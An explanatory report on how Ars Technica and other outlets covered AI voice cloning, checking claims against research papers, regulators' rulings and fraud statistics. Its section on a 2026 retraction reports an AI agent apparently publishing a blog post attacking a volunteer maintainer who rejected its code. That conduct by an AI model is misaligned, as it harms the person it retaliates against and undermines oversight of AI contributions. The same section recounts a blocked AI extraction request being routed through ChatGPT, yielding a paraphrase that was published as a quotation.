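# Ars Technica's coverage of AI voice cloning and audio deepfake misuse

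## What Ars Technica reported on cloned voices, and how to read it

Ars Technica is an American news website that covers technology, science and related politics. Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded it in 1998, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast has owned it since May 2008. In its early years it mostly passed on news from other technology sites, with a few paragraphs of comment and a link to the original. It did more of its own reporting after the sale, but it still relays other outlets' work.

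Since January 2023, Ars Technica has covered software that copies a person's voice and the people who misuse it. Some phone families and pose as a relative in trouble. Others sent a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. This account is based on headlines, other outlets' descriptions and primary documents, not on the full stories.

### The terms

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. Most clones are made with text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. Text-to-speech is old and mostly harmless, and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa depend on it. Older programs generally needed a lot of recorded speech to produce a voice, but the systems that made news in 2023 needed very little. Zero-shot cloning means using one short sample to copy a voice the model was never trained on.

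Voice clones have honest uses, such as letting people who have lost their voice to illness speak. An audio deepfake is any AI-made recording, whether or not it uses a cloned voice, that someone passes off as real.

An impostor scam is fraud in which the caller or writer pretends to be someone the victim trusts, with or without AI. Con artists were phoning grandparents with stories about jail and bail money long before anyone could clone a voice from a video clip. They can also use caller ID spoofing to display a number that is not their own. So a grandmother can see her grandson's number and mistake the caller's voice for his even when no voice has been cloned.

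A robocall is an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. PC Gamer's *In a targeted attack on phone spammers* gives telemarketing and political campaigns as the common uses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, polices robocalls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). According to *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Act forbids using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a home line unless the recipient has expressly agreed beforehand or an exception applies. It also restricts such calls to mobile phones and emergency lines.

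### The stories

These are the main ones, in order:

- January 2023: "Microsoft's new AI can simulate anyone's voice with 3 seconds of audio", by Benj Edwards, on a Microsoft research system named VALL-E.
- 6 March 2023: Ars Technica's *Thousands scammed by AI voices mimicking loved ones in emergencies* (2023), which relayed a Washington Post article.
- Early 2024: coverage of the FCC and robocalls with AI-made voices.
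- 6 December 2024: "Your AI clone could target your family, but there's a simple defense", by Edwards, on the FBI's advice that families agree on a secret word.
- 7 August 2025: an explainer on how phone attacks with voice clones work, a subject that the security company Group-IB had analysed.

Other writers' references to Ars Technica's stories provide some details. Harrison Dupré's *New Microsoft AI Can Clone Your Voice From Three Seconds of Audio*, a short piece for the news site Futurism, referred readers to the VALL-E story by its full headline. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI tool to wow and annoy us* (2023) credited Edwards with pointing out that Microsoft had not shared the code. TechSpot's *New Microsoft AI can accurately mimic a human voice* took from Ars Technica the detail that VALL-E builds on EnCodec, an audio technology from Meta. Defensive Computing Checklist's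 *Fake Voices*, a page of links on voice fraud, lists the secret-word story's date, headline and author. PC Gamer's *FBI recommends coming up with a secret word or phrase* repeated that story's advice and credited Ars Technica.

All five stories started with a document from outside Ars Technica: a research paper, a newspaper article, a regulator's ruling, an FBI notice and a security company's analysis. This is common in technology news and is not a fault in the coverage, but it means the evidence is in those documents.

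A relayed story has to be traced to its origin before anyone weighs it, because repetition looks like confirmation. Verma (2023), in *They thought loved ones were calling for help*, reported in the Washington Post on 5 March 2023 on Canadian families who had taken calls from fake relatives. Mollman (2023), in *Scammers are using voice-cloning A.I. tools to sound like victims’ relatives*, retold the story for Fortune the same day. Ars Technica relayed it a day later, and on 10 March the blog ISPR Presence News reposted the original with an extract from Ars Technica's coverage. The victims' accounts all came from the Post, though someone who saw the story in all four places might reasonably have thought that four newsrooms had looked into it.

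In the extract the blog chose, Ars Technica noted that courts had not yet decided whether companies are liable for harm from voice deepfakes. It also pointed to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which had told firms to know the foreseeable risks of an AI product before they sell it.

Details also get lost between reports. In The Conversation's *Voice deepfakes are calling*, computer security researchers described a call in a relative's cloned voice and wrote that thousands of people "were scammed this way in 2022". They estimated the year's losses to simulated voices at $11 million. Verma cites what looks like the same sum from the FTC, but as the loss from all phone calls by people posing as friends or family, with no separate figure for clones. If the sums are the same, The Conversation's article attributed all of those losses to voice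 cloning.

A careful reader would also need to go beyond the Post's report to what the families heard, what investigators could establish and what the FTC counted. The Post's own headline called what happened "an AI scam", a conclusion the reader would want to test.

### Three checks

A story about cloned voices may include claims about what software can do, how somebody misused it, or what the law forbids. The evidence for each kind of claim comes from a different kind of source.

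Readers can check a capability claim against the research paper to see what the researchers measured and what they compared it with. In a passage that TechSpot quoted, Microsoft's researchers reported that VALL-E significantly outperformed the best existing zero-shot system on how natural the speech sounded and how closely it resembled the speaker. That comparison between pieces of software doesn't show whether a mother, in a panic and on a bad line, would mistake the cloned voice for her son's, which is probably what people wonder when they read that a machine "can simulate anyone's voice". Microsoft did not release the code, so at the time outsiders could judge the system only by the paper and a set of the company's own samples.

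Checking coverage against the paper can also reveal small changes in the retelling. TechSpot quoted the researchers as writing that "it is possible to build a detection model" to recognise VALL-E's output. Harrison Dupré, describing the same few lines, wrote that the researchers claimed to be working on incorporating such a system, which turned a remark about what somebody could build into a project under way. Nothing suggests that Ars Technica made this mistake.

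A claim that someone misused voice cloning needs evidence that they used a clone. The victim's certainty about the voice is weak evidence, because people were just as certain before the software existed. Thomas Brewster, a reporter whose reaction to the Post's article appears in Security Boulevard's *Voice-Clone AI Scams* (2023), thought it "not 100% clear" that the callers had used AI cloning, and suggested that people may simply be easier to dupe over the phone. Another commenter in the same round-up denied that anyone could yet mimic a voice accurately from a voicemail or a social media clip, which was too strong a claim given what Microsoft had demonstrated two months earlier. Brewster's position is more reasonable, because he accepts that the tools worked and questions whether these criminals used them. A recording of the call, a forensic analysis or a confession would do much to settle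 the question.

It is unclear from the headline "Thousands scammed by AI voices" alone who counted the victims, or whether the article distinguishes voice cloning from impostor scams in general. Larger figures raise similar questions. Group-IB cites an industry projection that AI-enabled fraud will cost the world $40 billion by 2027, up from about $12 billion in 2023. That total includes fraud with faked images and video, so it does not measure voice cloning specifically, and the $40 billion is a forecast, not a record of actual losses.

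To check a legal claim, a reader needs the ruling and the record of what came after it. The FCC (2024) headlined its press release of 8 February 2024 "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". The ruling, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), is narrower. It confirmed that the existing limits in the TCPA, which depend largely on consent, apply to AI-generated voices in robocalls. It did not prohibit all such voices, as a legal analysis on JD Supra explained. Because the regulator wrote the overstated headline, a news outlet could have quoted it accurately and still misled readers.

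A ruling establishes what the law forbids, but not whether anybody paid a fine or went to prison. To find that out, a reader has to follow the case through the agencies and the courts, often for a year or more after news coverage has stopped.

### The 2026 retraction

Ars Technica later fired the man who wrote two of these stories, for a reason unrelated to voice cloning.

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. The agent had apparently written a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Shambaugh had neither said nor written the words the article attributed to him, and had not spoken to Ars Technica. One invented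 quotation, about the boundary between "human intent and machine output", was credited to his blog but does not appear there.

The article was up for less than two hours, from 2:40 pm to 4:22 pm, according to the retraction notice reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal two days later, a minor error that seems to come from confusing it with an editor's note of 15 February.

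In that note Fisher, the co-founder and now editor-in-chief, called the episode a "serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. He wrote that an AI tool had produced the quotations and that publishing them broke the site's written policy on AI material. He added that the site had reviewed recent work and found no further problems, and that this "appears to be an isolated incident".

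Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter who co-wrote the article, took the blame the same day in a post on Bluesky. By his account, he was in bed with COVID and a fever when he tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog post. A content policy blocked the request because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and put it in the article as a quotation without checking it against the blog. He insisted that humans had written the article and that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error.

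Harrison Dupré then broke the news that the site had dismissed Edwards, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. By 28 February his author page described his job in the past tense. Ars Technica said publicly only that it had finished its review and would not comment on personnel. In April it published a newsroom policy on AI. *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, an online summary by the pseudonymous zdw, describes a ban on using AI tools to generate, extract or summarise material that a reporter then attributes to a named source, which is more or less what Edwards had been doing.

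Edwards also wrote the 2023 VALL-E story and the 2024 secret-word story. The retracted article was not about voice cloning, and its retraction does not show that these earlier stories are wrong. Fisher's review offers little assurance that they are right, since "recent work" may well not reach back three years. It is sensible to check quotations in Edwards's stories before relying on them, as it was before the retraction, and readers can check these two stories against their sources. The secret-word advice is in the FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's notice of 3 December 2024, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, which tells families to "create a secret word or phrase" to verify one another's identity. The source for VALL-E is the paper by Microsoft's researchers.

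## Checking what a voice model can do: VALL-E and the three-second sample

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, wanted software that could copy a stranger's voice from a very short recording. They borrowed the method behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their model, VALL-E, produces speech in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of sound, so the sound has to come in pieces that the model can choose from a list.

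### From sound to codes and back

A digital recording is a long sequence of numbers. VALL-E works with audio that has 24,000 of them per second, and in the usual format each number can take any of 65,536 values. A model would struggle to predict that much data, so the researchers used EnCodec, Meta's audio codec, a program that compresses and decompresses audio.

Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, designed EnCodec to save internet bandwidth, not to copy voices. Its encoder, a neural network, reduces each second of sound to 75 short lists of numbers. EnCodec compares each list with the 1,024 entries in a table called a codebook and records the index of the closest one. The match is rarely exact, so EnCodec finds the closest entry to the remainder in another codebook, and repeats this until it has used every codebook.

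Wang and colleagues used eight codebooks, so each seventy-fifth of a second becomes eight codes, and a three-second sample becomes 1,800. The codes from the first codebook carry the broad features of the speech, including who is speaking, and those from later codebooks add fine detail. EnCodec's decoder adds up the entries that the codes point to and rebuilds the sound wave from the total.

Cloning a voice with VALL-E takes five steps:

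1. The user supplies a three-second recording, a transcript of it and the new text.
2. The software turns both pieces of text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, while EnCodec turns the recording into codes.
3. A language model works through the new speech from beginning to end and picks a code from the first codebook for each moment. It bases each choice on the phonemes, the sample's codes and the codes it has already picked.
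4. Another model fills in the codes from the other seven codebooks, one codebook at a time, with all eight sets of the sample's codes as a guide.
5. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished codes into sound.

In symbols, the two models together estimate

$$p(C \mid x, \tilde{C}) = p(c_1 \mid \tilde{c}_1, x)\prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_j \mid c_{<j}, x, \tilde{C})$$

where C is the full set of codes for the new speech, x is the phonemes, C with a wave over it is the sample's codes, and c with a number is the codes from one codebook. The term before the product sign is step 3, and the product is step 4.

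VALL-E continues in the voice of the sample, much as a chatbot continues a story from its opening lines. The sample doesn't change the models. When the researchers withheld the sample from the model in step 3, a score for similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the model in step 4 still had the sample. VALL-E makes the choices in step 3 partly at random, so the same request produces a slightly different reading each time.

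Earlier text-to-speech systems usually turned text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and a separate program turned the chart into sound. Developers trained these systems on clean studio recordings, at most 600 hours of them by Wang and colleagues' estimate. To add a new voice, they either trained the system further on that person's speech or built an extra component to capture its distinctive features. The results tended to be poor for voices that were not in the training data.

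Wang and colleagues instead used about 60,000 hours of English from LibriLight, a collection of audiobook recordings by some 7,000 speakers. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the team generated them with speech-recognition software and trusted that the quantity of data would make up for the transcription errors.

Wang and colleagues cite 2018 work that had already got good results from three seconds of speech, though only for speakers like those in the training data. VALL-E's advance was to work much better for unfamiliar speakers.

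### The tests

The researchers compared VALL-E with YourTTS, which they considered the best zero-shot system at the time. They tested both on clips of four to ten seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and on recordings from VCTK, in which 108 people with a range of English accents read sentences aloud. None of the test speakers were in VALL-E's training data.

They used four measures:

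- **Word error rate** is the number of mistakes that speech-recognition software makes when it transcribes the output, as a share of the words in the text. It shows whether the words are clear, not whose voice it is.
- **Speaker similarity** is a score from −1 to 1 from software that verifies people's identity by voice.
- **Listener similarity** is a rating from 1 to 5, by six native English speakers, of how much the output sounds like the original speaker.
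- **Naturalness** comes from 12 native speakers who compared two versions. The scale runs from −3 to 3, and in the results below VALL-E is the zero point.

| Test | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, word error rate | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| LibriSpeech, speaker similarity | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| LibriSpeech, listener similarity | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| LibriSpeech, naturalness | −0.12 | 0 | +0.17 |
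| VCTK, speaker similarity | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.546 |
| VCTK, listener similarity | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VCTK, naturalness | −0.23 | 0 | −0.04 |

On audiobook voices, VALL-E was clearly better than YourTTS, and the six listeners thought its clones were nearly as close to the speaker as real recordings. Its word error rate was still more than twice that of real speech. The team also had VALL-E continue a recording from its first three seconds, which lowered the rate to 3.8%. Part of the improvement came from the three seconds of real speech at the start.

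VALL-E's lead over YourTTS was much smaller on VCTK, whose speakers have many different accents. The comparison was a little unfair to VALL-E, because YourTTS had trained on 97 of the VCTK speakers. For the 11 who were new to both systems, VALL-E scored 0.389 for speaker similarity and YourTTS 0.331, while real recordings scored 0.528. Listeners found VALL-E very slightly more natural than the real VCTK recordings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed the result mainly to short sentences and to noise in some of the real recordings.

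VALL-E imitated voices more closely when given longer samples. Across all 108 VCTK speakers, its similarity score rose from 0.382 with three seconds of speech, the shortest sample tested, to 0.423 with five and 0.484 with ten.

These results are respectable for a research system, but only six people judged the clips, and nobody had to decide whether a clip was fake. There is even less evidence that VALL-E preserves a speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room, a claim that many news stories repeated. The researchers supported it with examples on a demonstration page but gave no scores.

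### What "three seconds" means

VALL-E needs only a three-second recording from the user, but Microsoft trained it on the equivalent of nearly seven years of continuous audio. Several writers confused the sample with the training. PC Gamer's headline was *This new AI can mimic human voices with only 3 seconds of training*, and BetaNews' *Microsoft unveils VALL-E, an advanced text-to-speech AI* described a system that can be "trained to speak like anyone's" from a three-second sample. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, tried VALL-E for his audiobook and sent Microsoft a few podcasts of his voice. He also wrote that it could be "trained on as little as three seconds".

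The mistake hides where the ability comes from. VALL-E can fill in the rest of a voice from three seconds because it was trained on thousands of others, so it does worse with kinds of voice that were less common in its training data. Wang and colleagues admit that even 60,000 hours of training data "still cannot cover everyone's voice", especially the voices of people with accents. The training data was mostly people reading aloud, so the range of speaking styles was narrow too. Some words also came out unclear, went missing or appeared twice.

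The words "3 seconds of audio" in Ars Technica's headline match the paper. "Anyone's voice" is a broader claim than the researchers made, though the article itself may well have qualified it. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's creepy new VALL-E AI can imitate anyone's voice*, which credited Ars Technica, went further still, saying that VALL-E "can accurately simulate anyone's voice".

Engadget's *Microsoft's VALL-E AI can mimic any voice from a short audio sample* also credited Ars Technica but made the opposite mistake. Engadget wrote that the voice "must be a close match to a voice in the training data". The paper contains no such condition, and VALL-E did reasonably well with speakers who were not in its training data. The claim appears in Engadget's summary of the paper, so it is not evidence of what Ars Technica wrote. Engadget's reporter listened to the samples and found some machine-like and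 others "surprisingly realistic", which is a fairer description than either headline.

Wang and colleagues warned that people could misuse VALL-E for "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". They suggested a detector as the remedy but did not report building or testing one. Tom's Guide turned this suggestion into an assurance, writing that Microsoft "has also ensured that a detection model can be built".

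Microsoft's more effective precaution was not sharing VALL-E. It labelled its page of samples "for research demonstration purposes only". There is no reason to think the people making scam calls in early 2023 had VALL-E.

### Later systems

*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, June 2024) presents a successor to VALL-E as the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". The original could produce unstable speech, and one way of steadying it risked trapping the model in an endless loop. If the code VALL-E 2 is about to use has come up too often in the last few steps, the system makes a more random choice. On LibriSpeech, this helped cut the word error rate from 3.1% to 1.5%, about the same as for real recordings.

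Chen and colleagues used "human parity" to mean that VALL-E 2 scored at least as well as real recordings for clarity, naturalness and similarity, and they limited the claim to LibriSpeech and VCTK. The claim needs some care even for those datasets. Listeners rated the LibriSpeech clones at 4.61 for similarity to the speaker and real recordings of the same person at 4.13. The clones probably scored higher because they copy the tone and room sound of the sample, while another real recording may differ in both. The voice-verification software gave the opposite result, scoring the clones at 0.643 and the real speech at 0.779. With ten-second samples from VCTK, listeners also preferred the real recordings, rating them 4.74 against 4.26 for the better version of VALL-E 2. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had no plans to put the system in a product or open it to the public.

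A year later, Microsoft did release a model that can clone voices. In *VibeVoice Technical Report*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) described software that generates long recordings such as podcasts, with up to 90 minutes of speech and as many as four speakers. It takes each voice from a recording the user provides. They did not specify a minimum length for that recording. In their own test, 24 listeners gave the larger version of the model 3.71 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.34 for a model from the voice company ElevenLabs.

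Microsoft put the VibeVoice text-to-speech code online on 25 August 2025 and removed it 11 days later. The company explained in a notice, still on the project's page (Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, 2025), that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe the misuse, so the notice does not prove fraud or impersonation.

By then Microsoft could no longer take the software back, because a volunteer had saved the code and models and republished them under the same name, *VibeVoice*. The smaller model was still available in 2026 in Microsoft's own *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

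Cloning no longer needs a big computer either. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a zero-shot cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). Anyone can download it, along with the code to train it further. Cloning can also be added to software that wasn't designed for it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how a small addition and fairly short extra training let a video generator copy the voice in a short recording. In a test with 30 speakers, the clones scored higher for similarity than those of five dedicated voice-cloning systems.

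The abstracts of these two papers do not give a sample length in seconds, so it would be wrong to attribute VALL-E's three-second figure to either system. The warnings about misuse have hardly changed. The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another cloning system from November 2026, lists impersonation and attempts to fool voice-verification systems, the same risks Wang and colleagues listed almost four years earlier.

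### Can listeners tell?

Two studies from 2025 examined how often a clone would fool somebody, which none of these scores measures. Both used clones made on ElevenLabs.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), from Queen Mary University of London and University College London, cloned 40 real voices from VCTK for *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They played single sentences to people in Britain, with 50 listeners in each experiment. In one experiment, which used only real voices and clones, listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human, a difference small enough to be chance.

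Another experiment added AI voices that were not copies of anyone. Listeners judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices to be human. The team also measured how well listeners could tell clones from real voices. On a standard scale where zero means not at all, listeners scored 0.10 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, 80 times as much as VALL-E needed, so their study does not test three-second samples. They also removed breaths and background noise from every recording, real or cloned, and remade any clones with obvious glitches. A criminal could clean up a recorded message in similar ways, but could hardly do so during a live conversation.

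Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used less material. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans, each from the person's recorded answers to two prompts, but did not give the length of the recordings in seconds. They asked 300 people whether single clips, typically a few seconds long, were real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper cites earlier studies that found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but with less advanced clones.

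The same team also ran a test that was closer to a scam call. Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the typical listener still said "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not just saying "same" to every pair.

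That is good evidence that strangers can mistake a clone for the real voice. It is weaker evidence about families, who know each other's voices far better than these listeners knew the speakers but would be panicking when they heard the clone. Neither study measured how familiarity and panic together affect a listener's ability to recognize a clone.

Practice may not help people much in telling AI voices from real ones. In the experiment described in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners any better at identifying them.

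## Checking a reported misuse: ElevenLabs and family-emergency scam calls

Microsoft kept VALL-E to itself, but the public soon had another voice-cloning tool. In January 2023 ElevenLabs, a start-up whose founders had worked at Google and the data company Palantir, opened a trial version of its text-to-speech software. Users uploaded between one and a few minutes of someone talking, typed some text and got it back in that person's voice. At first anyone could do this anonymously and for free, according to *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023), an Associated Press report that Fortune carried.

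People began abusing the tool within days. On 29 January, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posted fake clips of celebrities speaking. A voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. ElevenLabs wrote on Twitter the next day that it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

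It was clear without forensic analysis that Watson had not recorded the passage, but less clear which software had produced it. Vice found that a 4chan post with a wide selection of the clips also linked to ElevenLabs' beta, and suggested on that basis that people may have used it. ElevenLabs admitted to misuse in general but did not identify any particular clip. Its software was probably the source, and Vice was right not to make a stronger claim.

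A fake video of Joe Biden attacking transgender people, which drew hundreds of thousands of views in early February, was easier to check than a scam call, because a family that gets such a call has nothing to compare it with. Lajka reported that the video's makers had taken the pictures from a CNN broadcast of 25 January, in which Biden talked about sending tanks to Ukraine, so anyone could compare the two.

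### ElevenLabs' defence and its safeguards

ElevenLabs said people were "overwhelmingly" using its technology for positive purposes, and that it could trace any clip to the user who generated it.

ElevenLabs' claim about positive use is probably true, because it was selling to people who wanted to dub films or narrate books and newsletters, and they far outnumber trolls. But the company gave no figures, and outsiders could not count the uses. A service with many honest customers can still produce a lot of abusive clips.

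Tracing is more useful to the police than to the victim. It requires a copy of the audio, and phone calls are seldom recorded. It also works only for audio made with ElevenLabs. The Associated Press used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. Hany Farid, a co-author of one of the 2025 listening studies, told Lajka that tracking down creators would not mitigate the harm because the damage is already done.

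After the 4chan clips, ElevenLabs considered asking for payment details or full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand. It soon limited cloning to users who gave payment details. It later added more safeguards, though not before it was linked to the fake Biden robocall of January 2024. By 2025, according to Biometric Update, these included customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" meant to check that users are cloning their own voices, and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block would have stopped much of what appeared on 4chan, but it doesn't protect private individuals, such as the grandson impersonated in the Saskatchewan case.

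In March 2025, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested how well such protections worked. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular products, including ElevenLabs, lacked basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. The researchers could easily use each of the four to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Descript and Resemble AI had made this harder, though not impossible.

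Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the Consumer Reports test covered few products, relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves, and got no reply from some of them. The companies may also have tightened their rules since the test. But it is better evidence about safeguards than a company's own list of them. It doesn't contradict ElevenLabs' claim about positive use, because it measured how easy misuse was rather than how common.

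### "Thousands scammed by AI voices"

Ars Technica ran its headline five weeks after the 4chan clips appeared, on a story it relayed from the Washington Post. Verma's article in the Post opened with Ruth Card, a 73-year-old in Regina, Saskatchewan. A man who sounded just like her grandson Brandon phoned to say he was in jail and needed bail money. Card and her husband withdrew 3,000 Canadian dollars from their bank and hurried to a second branch for more. The manager there took them aside and said another customer had received a similar call, in which the voice turned out to be fake.

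Somebody certainly tried to defraud the Cards, but the evidence that the caller used a cloned voice is much weaker. It consists of Card's certainty that she was talking to Brandon and the bank manager's account of what had happened to somebody else. Both are consistent with a cloned voice, but also with a worried grandmother mistaking a young man with a similar accent for her grandson on a bad line.

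Verma used FTC figures to show the scale of the problem. In 2022 the agency received more than 36,000 reports of people posing as friends or family. About 5,100 of these involved phone calls, with losses of more than $11 million, or a little over $2,000 per report.

The FTC's figures don't show how many of the impostors used AI voices. Roughly six in seven of the reports did not involve a phone call, and many of those impostors would have needed only a text message or an email. The 5,100 calls include those from impostors who used their own voices, so the number made with cloned voices could have been anywhere from a handful to thousands. The people who filed reports also did not necessarily all lose money.

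The dates make "thousands" look even less likely. The FTC's figures are for 2022, and ElevenLabs did not open its beta until January 2023. Some of the 2022 callers may have used other cloning software, but ElevenLabs, which made convincing clones cheap and easy, came too late to explain that year's total.

So the counts do not support the headline. They would support "Thousands report scam calls from fake relatives, and some may have used AI." The article itself may well have drawn this distinction.

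Two years later, in 2025, Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* reported that the FTC still had no specific data on scams with cloned voices, only a total of more than 845,000 impostor scams of every kind in 2024. An executive at Pindrop, which sells fraud-detection tools, said in the same article that the pace of such scams had "fundamentally changed". That may be true, but the FTC's data was not enough to confirm it.

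### Why nobody has a good count

Very few people record their phone calls, and someone in a panic is unlikely to start recording. After the call ends, the victim's memory is usually the only evidence left.

That memory is a poor guide to whether the voice was a clone. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a tearful caller who claimed to be his son and said he was in jail after a car accident that had hurt a pregnant woman. "I'm in action mode," Schildhorn said of his state of mind. A person in that state is working out how to get the money rather than listening closely to the voice. The listening studies of 2025 did not test frightened parents, and the long history of these scams suggests that even a very bad imitation can fool them.

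Victims can also be wrong about whether a caller used a cloned voice. Some never suspect it, while others have read about voice cloning and assume it was used, perhaps because being fooled by a machine is less embarrassing than being fooled by a human impersonator.

Criminals may still use clones, and a 2024 case is far stronger evidence of this than Card's phone call, though it concerns a company and not a family. A finance worker in Hong Kong at the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad (2026) recounts in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that the worker had suspected a fraud but dropped his doubts when the others on the call looked and sounded right. The police accepted that all of them were deepfakes,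 and an ordinary mimic could hardly have supplied the faces of several colleagues.

### The FBI's count

In April 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published its first separate count of fraud involving AI. IC3 received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The FBI's announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, gives the same totals.

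Most of that money had little to do with scam calls impersonating relatives. This table combines a breakdown of AI losses from PPC Land, a marketing news site, with the totals for each type of fraud, mostly from an IC3 brochure.

| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to companies) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
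| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |
| All complaints, including types not listed | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

"AI" here covers cloned voices, chatbots that write messages, invented profiles and faked videos of celebrities. The FBI describes voice cloning in several of these frauds but gives no total for it. The closest figure is for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency. PPC Land puts those losses at more than $5 million. Even if every caller used a cloned voice, that would be less than 1% of the $893 million. AARP, an American organisation for older people, nevertheless listed "family in distress" calls first among its examples of what the $893 million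 covers, ahead of investment schemes.

IC3 counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so the count reflects what victims believed. The FBI warns that this misses victims who never realised AI was involved, and it surely does, but it can also include people who wrongly blamed AI. Nobody had confirmed AI's role in the business or investment losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) explains the method correctly but, a few paragraphs later, describes the business losses as having "a confirmed AI component". iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also uses the word "confirmed" for the investment losses.

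SecureWorld made a bigger mistake about older victims, writing that distress scams and tech-support fraud cost them $7.7 billion. That figure is the total that people aged 60 and over lost to all the crimes they reported to IC3, whether or not AI was involved. The FTC problem of 2023 was the same, but with a smaller sum.

According to Arshad, 12% of the 2025 scams that Americans described in a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance involved AI or a deepfake, while only about 2% of complaints to IC3 mentioned AI. One possible reason for the gap is that a survey can ask everyone about AI, while IC3 counts only the people who mention it. Neither source could examine the calls, and neither counts cloned voices separately.

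The FTC's figure of $11 million in reported losses for 2022 and the FBI's figure of $5 million for 2025 do not show that fake-relative calls are declining, because the two agencies collect complaints separately and define the scams differently. Victims also often don't report these calls.

### Cases from 2026

In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, then played a voice crying that she was sorry and scared. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, but her daughter had been at work the whole time.

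Arshad's headline in Fortune presents the voice clone as fact, but the article's evidence is that Del Mastro recognised the voice. She heard only a few words from someone sobbing, and that is about the hardest kind of speech to judge and the easiest to fake without software. A clone is quite possible, since the tools were cheap and good by then. The police were still investigating in October.

A case from that month has better evidence because the caller left a voicemail. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, reported for 404 Media on a fake message to a resident of Osceola County, Florida, from someone posing as Steve Moser of the sheriff's office. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said the scammers had cloned Moser's voice and used his picture. An expert could examine the voicemail, and Moser's colleagues could compare it with his real voice. Cole does not mention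 a forensic analysis, so the claim still rests on the sheriff's word. Her article also calls Moser the sheriff, but the local report she links to is about a sheriff's captain.

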